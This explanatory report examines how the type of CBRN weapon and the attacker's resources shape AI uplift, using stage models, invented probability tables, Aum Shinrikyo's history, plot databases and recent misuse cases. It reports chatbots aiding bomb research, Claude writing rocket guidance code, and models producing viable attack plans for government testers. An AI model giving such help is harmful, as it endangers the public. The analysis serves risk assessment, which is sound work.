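# How the Type of Weapon Determines Which Attackers AI Helps

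## What decides whether AI help becomes a working weapon?

When governments and AI companies ask whether an AI system could help someone kill on a large scale, they mostly have in mind chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The obstacle that stops an attacker depends on the weapon. It may be the difficulty of buying ingredients, a laboratory skill that takes years to learn, or a metal that hardly anyone outside governments possesses. An AI system that explains science well removes some of these obstacles but not others, so equally good answers from the same chatbot can help one attacker a great deal and another not at all.

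A chemical weapon harms people through the toxic action of a substance on the body. Attackers make such substances from precursors, ingredient chemicals that the law often controls. Working methods for the traditional agents have existed for decades. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation study that drew on a year of expert surveys and interviews, identifies the lasting difficulties as getting precursors in quantity and handling the product without poisoning oneself or attracting attention.

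A biological weapon uses living organisms, or toxins they produce, to cause disease or death. Organisms multiply, so a small amount can become a large one, and a contagious agent keeps spreading after the attack. But organisms also die, mutate and behave unpredictably, which is why Bajema and Zarka emphasize the practical work of keeping an agent alive and effective until it reaches people.

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes vast resources and specialised facilities, which software cannot replace.

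A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material that was made for medicine or industry. The best-known form is the "dirty bomb". Unlike a nuclear weapon, it causes no nuclear explosion and needs no fissile material, so conclusions about how hard it is to build a nuclear bomb don't apply to it. People often apply them anyway, because both weapons involve radiation and get treated as one category. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defines the two separately and tests each against its own sequence of steps.

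### From an idea to an attack

Bajema and Zarka divide the work into five stages. Research means finding out what to make and how. Acquisition means getting the materials, equipment and workspace. Production turns these into the harmful substance or component, first in small amounts and then in useful ones. Weaponisation makes the product usable as a weapon, which can involve stabilising it, building a device and testing it. Delivery gets the weapon to its target. An attacker has to manage all five, so even excellent research does not make up for failed production.

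How much each stage matters depends on the weapon. Gupta and colleagues asked volunteers to plan fictional attacks. The chemical and biological plans had to cover production, weaponisation and deployment, while the radiological plans had no separate weaponisation stage. The nuclear plans left out production and covered transport and a border crossing, in a scenario the researchers modelled on real cases. A "nuclear" score in that study therefore measures how well someone plans to move something dangerous, not whether they could build a bomb.

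Every stage needs knowledge, hands-on skill, and materials and equipment. Knowledge is what one person can write down and another can read. Hands-on skill is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A recipe can give the kneading time, but a baker learns how the dough should feel only through practice. Materials and equipment are things the attacker either has or doesn't have. The binding constraint is the requirement that would still stop the attacker if all the others were met.

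AI helps much more with some of these inputs than with others. It supplies knowledge directly. It can help partly with skill. Bajema and Zarka expect it to put some of the experts' know-how into words and to suggest fixes when an experiment fails, but not to replace the dexterity and judgement of an experienced technician. It cannot provide materials, although it may help someone look for them.

The available tests mostly measure knowledge, where AI was always likely to do well. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) sort the stages of a biological attack by the kind of obstacle each presents. Planning is mostly limited by information, acquisition by physical access and supplier checks, and the later stages by tacit skill or practical operations. They note that most existing evaluations concentrate on the information-heavy stages, and that there are no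 agreed tests for turning an agent into a weapon or delivering it. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) gave tacit knowledge as one reason AI's contribution in biology is so hard to measure. A high score on a written test is therefore good evidence of a model's knowledge but rather poor evidence that its help would lead to a working weapon.

### Who is asking

An obstacle that stops one attacker may barely slow another, so it helps to separate attackers into four tiers by skill and resources. A novice has little money and little or no training in the relevant science. A trained individual has scientific training but no weapons experience or institutional support, and may have a few partners. An organised group is a non-state organisation with money, premises and several specialists. A state programme is a government weapons effort, whether new or decades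 old.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit GovAI, ranks potential biological attackers in a similar way and gives each class a rough budget. The lowest class is one to five people with at most an undergraduate degree and between $10,000 and $1 million. The second is one to five people with relevant doctorates and the same budget. The third is groups with up to tens of people with doctorates and $1 million to $100 million. Two larger classes, with budgets reaching $10 billion, may include states.

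Attackers in a higher tier don't always spend more. According to estimates collected by Righetti, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, roughly double the figure for South Africa's state biological weapons programme. A government's main advantage over a cult is that it can run a laboratory for years without fearing a raid by its own police.

The tier also affects what kind of AI an attacker can use. Bajema and Zarka expect well-resourced states to build specialised models on data that nobody else has. Everyone else will probably rely on public systems, which sometimes give wrong answers that sound right. An expert will catch many of these errors, but a novice, who has the most to learn from a chatbot, may not. Several experts in the Vienna study doubted that anyone who needs AI for basic technical questions could put the answers into practice.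 That seems fair for a complete beginner, but less convincing for a trained person who works in a neighbouring field, has good practical skills and lacks only some specialist knowledge.

### Uplift and intent

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other public sources, such as a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook, even if the transcript looks alarming. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the volunteers without an AI model use ordinary internet search.

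The word "uplift" fits all four tiers, though usage varies. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to less skilled attackers, and "raising the ceiling" for AI extending what capable ones can do. Both terms usually assume that AI improves steps along an existing route to a weapon. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, justified that assumption for biological weapons on the grounds that, as of September 2025, nobody had credibly claimed that a model was suggesting a previously unknown route.

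An attack needs both capability, which is what the attacker could do, and intent, which is what the attacker wants and decides to do. Uplift concerns capability. The paper *Nuclear Terrorism* lists four M's required for a terrorist nuclear device: motivation, material, mind-power and movement. Motivation is the intent, and the other three make up the capability.

One common argument for worrying about AI starts from this distinction. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which takes the idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky, describes the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who wish to use one as two groups that barely overlap. AI could give the second group the skills of the first, and so create dangerous people without changing what anyone wants.

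Bajema and Zarka think much of the literature is premature, because lower barriers do not produce intent and people who do want to cause mass harm can usually get conventional weapons more easily. Righetti's estimates account for both capability and intent. If future AI could coach laboratory work and help plan an operation, Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic would rise sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. The risk rises less than the number of capable people because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which Righetti assumes fewer attempts per person. A model that counted only capable people would therefore overstate the increase in risk by more than half. The sevenfold figure is only a best guess, since the ranges around the two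 probabilities overlap.

### Two simple models

Suppose each input gets a score between 0 and 1: K for knowledge, S for skill, M for materials and equipment. The weakest-link model sets an attacker's capability equal to the smallest of them:

capability = min(K, S, M)

If M is 0.05, raising K from 0.3 to 0.9 changes nothing, because materials are still the binding constraint. On this view, an AI system matters only if it improves the weakest input.

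The chain model treats each input as a step with its own chance of success and multiplies:

chance of success = K × S × M

Downes and Hobbs (2017) explain in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* that engineers used this kind of calculation for reactor safety before analysts applied it to terrorism. Economics has a similar model in Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, where one badly done task can spoil the whole product. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies that theory to AI and finds that the return to improving any one step depends on how well the other steps go. In these models, unlike in the weakest-link model, help with a strong input still makes some difference, but very little when another input is close to zero.

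This table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Nobody has measured the real chances, so the numbers only show how the arithmetic works. The first four rows are for a novice, and the last is for a state that already has fissile material.

| Attacker and weapon (invented numbers) | K, S, M without AI | K, S, M with AI | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Extra successes per million attempts |
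|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, chemical | 0.8, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.36, 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.62% | 1.35 | 4,200 |
| Novice, biological | 0.3, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.10, 0.5 | 0.75% | 3% | 4 | 22,500 |
| Novice, radiological | 0.5, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.05 | 1.25% | 2.7% | 2.16 | 14,500 |
| Novice, nuclear | 0.2, 0.05, 0.0001 | 0.8, 0.10, 0.0001 | 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 8 | 7 |
| State with fissile material, nuclear | 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 | 37.8% | 56.7% | 1.5 | 189,000 |

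Among novices, AI raises the chance of success by far the most in relative terms for nuclear weapons, but adds by far the fewest successes. It makes a novice nuclear attacker eight times as likely to succeed, which adds seven successes per million attempts. It makes a novice biological attacker four times as likely to succeed, which adds 22,500 successes per million attempts.

When AI doesn't change M, M cancels out of the ratio, which then depends only on how much knowledge and skill improved. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect the low M that stops the attacker. The absolute gain is M multiplied by the improvement in K × S, so a tiny M reduces it to almost nothing. The chemical row shows a different limit. Knowledge there starts at 0.8, so even perfect information could raise it by only a quarter.

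In the weakest-link model, the chemical, radiological and nuclear novices gain nothing from AI, because materials are their limiting factor with or without it. Only the biological novice improves, because the limiting factor in that invented example is skill, which AI doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The two models differ on small gains, but in both the biological novice is the one to worry about.

For a state, with M at 0.9, the same broad kind of help raises the chance of success from 37.8% to 56.7%. The ratio is only 1.5, but the absolute gain is 27,000 times the novice's. A single answer to whether AI helps people build nuclear weapons will therefore be badly wrong for some of those people.

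How developers measure uplift affects what they report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a framework in which the developer promises to detect "material uplift" by comparing people with and without the model, but doesn't specify how much uplift counts as material. A threshold set as a ratio would flag the nuclear novice first, while one set as an absolute gain would flag the state first and then the biological novice.

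Absolute gains also leave out how much harm each success does. Anterola and colleagues define risk as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm when one does. In the table, the chemical novice's extra successes outnumber the nuclear novice's by 600 to 1. But a nuclear detonation in a city could well do more than 600 times the harm of a small chemical attack, in which case the nuclear row would matter more. That result depends on the invented 0.0001 chance of obtaining fissile material, and a novice's real chance may be far lower.

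### Where the arithmetic misleads

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives the correct overall chance only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. People often multiply the averages for all attackers instead. If ten attackers in a hundred can manage production and ten can manage weaponisation, this method gives one in a hundred who can do both. But if they are the same ten people, because both stages require the same laboratory skills, the true figure is ten in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chance of success at each step separately for each tier of attacker, given success at the step before.

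Attackers can also try again. Over ten independent attempts, AI raises the hypothetical biological novice's chance of at least one success from 7% to 26%. An essay from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, applies the same reasoning to nuclear terrorism, where a 10% chance each year becomes a near certainty over 50 years. Treating attempts as independent may overstate the attacker's chances, though. Someone who fails because a culture died may do better the next time, but someone who can't find a seller for plutonium will usually fail again for the same reason, and each new approach to a seller gives the police another chance to notice.

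The table's most serious simplification is that it holds M, the chance of obtaining materials, fixed. AI may also help attackers obtain materials, and there is often more than one way to do so. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 14%. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues warn that a single small number for acquisition, or for delivery, understates the risk. If AI also doubled M in the chemical row, from 0.05 to 0.10, the overall ratio would double from 1.35 to 2.7. Righetti's interviewees compared the defences against biological attack to layers of Swiss cheese, where losing several layers at once does far more damage than losing any one.

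Anterola and colleagues think the weakest-link argument offers only temporary comfort, because laboratory automation and biological design software could turn some physical barriers, such as skill and equipment, into problems of information. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Bajema and Zarka disagreed that year, but said robotics could quickly change their assessment. Any such change could come in jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, automating one step brings little benefit until AI is good enough to take over several neighbouring steps together. A long run of evaluations showing little effect would therefore be weak evidence about the next model.

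Replacing the invented numbers with expert estimates does not solve much. Downes and Hobbs found published figures for the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism that ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. One well-known model put the chance that a terrorist group would succeed in buying nuclear material on the black market at 20%, based on two groups that had tried and failed. Anterola and colleagues see the same weakness in biology, where there have been too few attacks to check any estimate against. Downes and Hobbs still consider such models useful for laying out assumptions, so that people who disagree can find the step where they differ. The table above is useful for the same purpose, but for little more.

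Their deeper objection is that terrorists watch what defenders do and change their plans, whereas a reactor pump does not respond to an engineer's estimate of its failure rate. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell while hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose, and the overall toll on civilians stayed about the same. Each row of the table assumes an attacker who has settled on one weapon and will stick with it. A real attacker may consider all four weapons, as well as guns and explosives, and choose whichever seems most likely to work.

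## What has stopped past attackers, and what have recent ones asked AI to do?

Between 1990 and 1995, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological and chemical weapons and looked into nuclear ones. Only its chemical weapons killed anyone. The cult had the same leader throughout, and much the same wealth and motives, so most of the difference in results must come from the weapons themselves.

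### One cult, three kinds of weapon

The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project, and the team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult.

Aum started with biological weapons. After losing badly in Japan's February 1990 general election, it turned to more violent plans and opened its first weapons laboratory that year. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* recounts that members made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near US bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The toxin was harmless because it was crudely made, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about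 the smell, but no one was hurt. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, the attack failed because the sprayers kept clogging and the cult was unknowingly using a harmless strain.

The harmless strain was a failure of knowledge that a well-informed adviser might have caught, but the bad production and clogged sprayers look more like the result of a lack of practical skill. Danzig emphasized this skill when the study came out, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a trained virologist, and skill with viruses does not automatically carry over to bacteria.

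NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that Aum's biological programme is the largest uncovered outside a government. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from its failure that biological weapons may be much harder for terrorists to make than many had alleged. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on one programme, and a cult with the same budget and one good bacteriologist might have had more success.

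Aum had much more success with chemical weapons. It killed seven people with sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, by Zanders's count in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult included trained chemists, and it bought its ingredients before today's controls on precursors existed. It also had time, because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a registered religion.

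Even so, the chemical programme fell far short of its aims. The cult built a plant to make nerve agent in bulk but never got it working properly. The Tokyo attack used a hurried, impure batch and a crude method of release, which probably saved many lives. Aum knew how to make the agent, but its main obstacles were producing it on a large scale and delivering it.

The nuclear effort barely began. Members looked for uranium on a ranch the cult had bought in Western Australia and asked about nuclear weapons in Russia, but neither brought the cult close to a weapon. Uranium ore needs extensive processing before it can be used in a bomb, including enrichment, which the cult could not do despite its wealth. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats both programmes as engineering projects, and on that view the nuclear one stalled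 before any engineering could start.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses Aum as its example of a group that could do far more damage with step-by-step guidance from an AI system. The argument is somewhat persuasive for the biological programme. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, found that repeated failure did not put the cult off, and someone who keeps trying gains more from a good explanation of each failure than someone who gives up after the first. But the people doing the work were bad at growing bacteria, and it isn't clear how much of an explanation they could have put into practice. The argument hardly applies to the nuclear programme, because the cult had nothing to work on.

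### How often past plots succeeded

Studying one group, however closely, reveals little about how often attackers in general succeed, so researchers use the Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), a database of plots by people outside governments. Gupta and colleagues used rates from it to set the thresholds for their planning study. They counted only plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, which excluded, for instance, cases where police had found only a laptop with information on pathogens and cases where someone held an agent just to make threats.

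| Weapon | Plots | Plots in which attackers used the agent | Plots with 100 or more casualties | Worst outcomes below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) | not given |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 | 4 plots with 10 or more casualties |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 | 1 plot with 50 casualties |

Using an agent well is also much harder than just using it. Of the 214 chemical attacks, 203 caused fewer than 100 casualties, including the injured.

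There are no attacks with nuclear weapons to count, so Gupta and colleagues used a separate, non-public dataset on missing nuclear and radioactive material. It lists 23 known thefts or rogue transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. Gupta and colleagues treat the other four cases, or 17%, as a possible success rate for theft and smuggling. This is not a success rate for nuclear weapons, because a thief who keeps the material would still have to build a bomb and may not have enough material for one.

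The third column shows that people who set out to use a chemical agent got as far as using it about twice as often as those who chose a biological one, and nearly eight times as often as those who chose a radiological one. These gaps are large enough to take seriously, and they fit what happened to Aum.

The zeros in the casualty column deserve much less weight. If biological plots had the same chance of causing 100 casualties as chemical plots, about 2.8%, the chance of seeing no such case in 89 independent plots would be about 8% (0.972^89). For 42 radiological plots, it would be about 30%. The radiological zero, in particular, is therefore weak evidence that radiological plots are less likely than chemical ones to cause 100 casualties.

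A count of zero can also depend on the start date. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated restaurant food in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. POICN begins in 1990, so it doesn't include this attack. If it began a few years earlier, the count would be about one in 90 plots instead of zero.

A more serious problem with the number of plots is that the database probably misses many more failures than attacks, which makes attackers look more successful than they are. A chemical attack tends to get noticed, but an abandoned plot usually does not unless the police find it. If another 387 chemical plots had been abandoned unnoticed, the share that led to use would be 28% instead of 55%. Nobody knows how many plots are missing, or whether the number differs by weapon.

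For nuclear thefts, the error probably runs in the other direction. Authorities often learn that material is missing by catching someone trying to sell it. Undiscovered thefts don't appear in the dataset, and their material hasn't been recovered. Counting ten such thefts would cut the recovery rate from 83% to 58%. Even if the list were complete, having only 23 cases would leave a wide margin of error.

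The published rates combine all attackers, which is their biggest weakness for judging who gains from AI. Eleven mass-casualty attacks in 387 chemical plots is consistent with every plot having about a 3% chance of causing mass casualties, but also with 20 well-organised plots having an even chance and the other 367 having almost none. In the second case, a chatbot that made novices twice as capable would hardly change the total, while one that turned a few novices into organised groups would change it a lot.

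### A laboratory insider and a would-be state

An attack in the United States shows how much the tier of attacker matters. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and members of Congress, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. As far as the FBI could establish, the letters were the work of one man, whereas Aum had a large staff and tens of millions of dollars but hurt nobody with anthrax.

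The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the sender already had almost everything that Aum lacked, including years of practice with the organism and a working laboratory, so he would have had little need for a chatbot's help. An insider like this is hard to place in any ranking of attackers by money or numbers, because he was one person with skill and equipment that came from a government.

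Islamic State was an organised group that had some of a state's resources for a while. From 2014 it governed large parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul, a major city with a university and factories. It made crude sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, and used it and chlorine in dozens of attacks. Its specialists could work openly and fail repeatedly because the group itself policed the area. Chemical attacks still caused only a small share of the deaths it inflicted, and the programme declined as the group lost Mosul and its other cities in 2017.

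Territory gave Islamic State premises, staff and time, which AI systems do not provide. This is one reason to monitor wars as well as AI models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges it likely or probable that more regional conflict would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly because attackers would succeed more often. This estimate is very uncertain, particularly for biological attacks. If it is right, AI will be most useful to groups in places where no one can raid their laboratories.

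### What violent actors have asked AI to do

By late 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about how violent people use AI. Nearly all of it concerns bombs, guns, rockets and drones.

Individuals and small cells typically ask AI for help with explosives or planning. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, written about that case, argues that a chatbot can adapt a method to an attacker's circumstances and give more coherent guidance than an anonymous forum. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators say the cell included several doctors, who chose explosives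 despite their scientific education.

*"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), a review by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes plots that year in which people used AI to get information about explosives, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics. Some asked about chemicals, but as ingredients for explosives, so a headline about a terrorist asking a chatbot for chemistry help may have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

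The best evidence on an organised group comes from Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both of the group's factions set up AI units, and Islamic State trained commanders. Fighters used chatbots to plan attacks, build more powerful explosives, maintain weapons and keep their operations secret. One told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" but "AI gives you accuracy", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

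AI's advice didn't always help. One faction asked AI how to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump. The advice may have been poor, or it may have been sound but hard to follow without a lot of practice. Either way, the fighters had instructions but lacked the skill, and Aum's biologists were in roughly the same position.

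Juelich describes the group's use of AI as still conventional, but adds that some former members said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The study reports no actual chemical or biological weapons project. The 27 former members can't speak for the whole organisation, and they may remember or present things selectively. According to ADF Magazine, a military magazine covering Africa, their involvement ended no later than 2024, so they were describing models much weaker than those of 2026.

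AI companies can see some activity that interviewers can't. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to help design weapons or write weapons software, and in the other two they used it for procurement or intelligence gathering.

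In the Yemeni case, a cell in the north of the country used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. The Russian drone developers were a small freelance team with ties to a university, while the actors in China included a researcher linked to military institutions. According to Anthropic, the actors in the four development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. AI saved them labour on writing code, which is a very small part of the work of making a biological or chemical weapon.

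Five other cases in the report concern biology, and they are the only ones that relate to any of the four weapon types. The users were working scientists, most with state backing, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. One case began with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the application. In another, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In a third, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The last two involved venoms and toxins and had largely medical aims.

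If any of this research were to feed a weapons programme, it would be a case of what Bajema and Zarka call raising the ceiling, because the people involved had laboratories, colleagues and training, and wanted to work faster. None of the five cases resembles the one most discussed in public, a novice using a chatbot. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

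Anthropic's report includes six conventional cases, five biological cases with no asserted intent to harm, and no chemical, radiological or nuclear cases. The Boko Haram account involves only conventional weapons. None of these accounts describes anyone using AI to develop a working chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

That absence is only somewhat reassuring. If the 518 plots in POICN are spread over about 30 years, they come to roughly 13 chemical, three biological and one or two radiological plots a year worldwide. One company watching its own users for nine months could easily see none of them, even if every plotter had started using AI. Anthropic also presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, so they are not a complete count. The company points out that openly malicious users are usually unsophisticated, since capable people can make dangerous work look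 like ordinary science. Its filters will therefore tend to detect clear intent in novices but not in experts, whose requests are more likely to look ambiguous.

This evidence also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what Boko Haram's bomb-makers or the Delhi cell would have managed with only a search engine. Tests of the models have the same gap. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, including bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid (recounted in Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The plans show a serious failure of the safeguards, but not how much the models add to what an attacker could do with a search engine.

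### Habit or constraint?

Many terrorism researchers are not surprised that attackers ask AI about bombs. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, emphasises that terrorists like technology that is cheap, easy to get and reliable. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, likewise expects groups to prefer methods that work, although they do adopt new tools over time. On this view, a group with an AI that is excellent at teaching chemistry will mostly use it to build better bombs. A bomb is easier to test than an unfamiliar pathogen, and the builder can learn from a failed test. The pathogen may do nothing, or kill the people handling it.

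If that is right, AI companies may be focusing on the wrong threats. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges them to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN ones and to hire experts in terrorism. Juelich similarly complains that the focus on chemical and biological scenarios overlooks what groups already do with AI. The complaint is partly fair, but companies can work on both kinds of threat, and frequency is a poor guide to priorities when the rare event could be thousands of times worse.

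Others reply that attackers' past choices reflected the constraints of the time. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Bergen (2026) thinks politicians badly exaggerated this threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He finds that terrorists in those years only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality, and that the barriers to anything better were very high. Even so, he now thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably enable terrorists, who are often well educated, to create pathogens that earlier militants could not.

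There is good evidence that at least some groups wanted weapons they could not get. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, reports that after the 2001 attacks, US forces in Afghanistan found plans to produce chemical agents, laboratories for chemical and biological work, and evidence of ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. Habit can't explain those efforts. Yet al-Qaeda carried out the attacks with hijacked aircraft, a method that was ready to use, so its history partly supports both the view that attackers are held back by inability and the view that they keep to familiar methods.

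Methods that are now familiar were once new. The West Point article itself recalls that modern terrorism grew up partly around dynamite, which was new in 1867. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the mistake of assuming that the future will contain nothing worse than the past. Forecasters can easily make this mistake with the POICN rates, which describe attackers who had no AI help. The rates remain the best available starting point, but a forecaster who uses them unchanged assumes that AI makes no difference.

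The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because attackers differ. The doctors in Delhi presumably knew more biology than most terrorists but still chose a bomb. For people like them to choose biological weapons, AI would have to change what they want as well as what they can do. Aum wanted mass death and kept working on biological weapons for years despite failing. Very few groups have been like Aum, so averages over all terrorists are a poor guide to them.

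Aum also preferred methods that worked, so it switched from biology to chemistry after its biological attacks failed. If an AI system had helped its scientists overcome their failures with anthrax, they might have stayed with biology for the same reason.

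## Chemical weapons: who gains from AI if the knowledge is already public?

Aum Shinrikyo's chemists did not have to invent their weapon, because much of the chemistry of the traditional agents had long been in print. For the same reason, many specialists expect AI to add little to chemical weapons. They think the obstacles for attackers are getting controlled precursors, handling the product safely and making it in large enough quantities.

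The knowledge needed to make chemical weapons is largely public, if "knowledge" means what someone can write down. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, had 15 experts study AI during 2025. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), puts tacit knowledge first among the historical obstacles to making these weapons, ahead of precursors, equipment and supply chains. Tacit knowledge here means the experience a chemist needs to fix a reaction that goes wrong, improve it and scale it up.

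The record of amateur plots is consistent with this. Jogalekar (2025), in *The Sarin shortcut*, an opinion article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts more than a dozen plots to make or use ricin, a plant poison, but knows of no publicly documented amateur attempt to make a nerve agent. Jogalekar attributes this to scarce and closely watched precursors, not to ignorance of chemistry. Ricin is on the strictest international list too, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, so the law can't explain the difference. But ricin comes from a common plant, which nobody can police the way they police a specialist chemical.

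The lack of nerve-agent attempts is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because abandoned plots often go unnoticed and fear of the agents themselves may also have put amateurs off.

One common test of AI models' knowledge of chemical weapons and explosives has 408 multiple-choice questions, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 58.6% to 78.2% for several language models on this test, where guessing would give 25%. The report adds that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate any practical ability to misuse chemistry.

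*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, reaches a similar view. Researchers have got language models to describe routes to a nerve agent, but the ingredients remain tightly regulated. The review still warns against complacency, since even small reductions in difficulty add up. It also notes that models sometimes invent reactions or give false safety procedures, which could kill someone who follows them.

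### How governments control precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a weapon unless someone makes, keeps or uses it for a permitted purpose, in an amount that fits that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not the convention lists the chemical.

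The Convention's three lists, or schedules, determine only which chemicals governments must report and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and close precursors with hardly any civilian use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

Every year each member state declares what its facilities did with these chemicals and what they expect to do next. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, the UK's figures come from companies, universities and government bodies, and the declaration for the past year is due within 90 days of the year's end.

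OPCW inspectors then visit production facilities above a size threshold to check the declarations. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention counts 24 inspections in the first eleven months of 2024 and 393 in all. According to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, the visits are cooperative, and inspectors verify what a state has declared rather than investigating the state. A visit can expose the misuse of a declared plant, but it won't find a laboratory that nobody declared. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, at very short notice, and the other state may not refuse.

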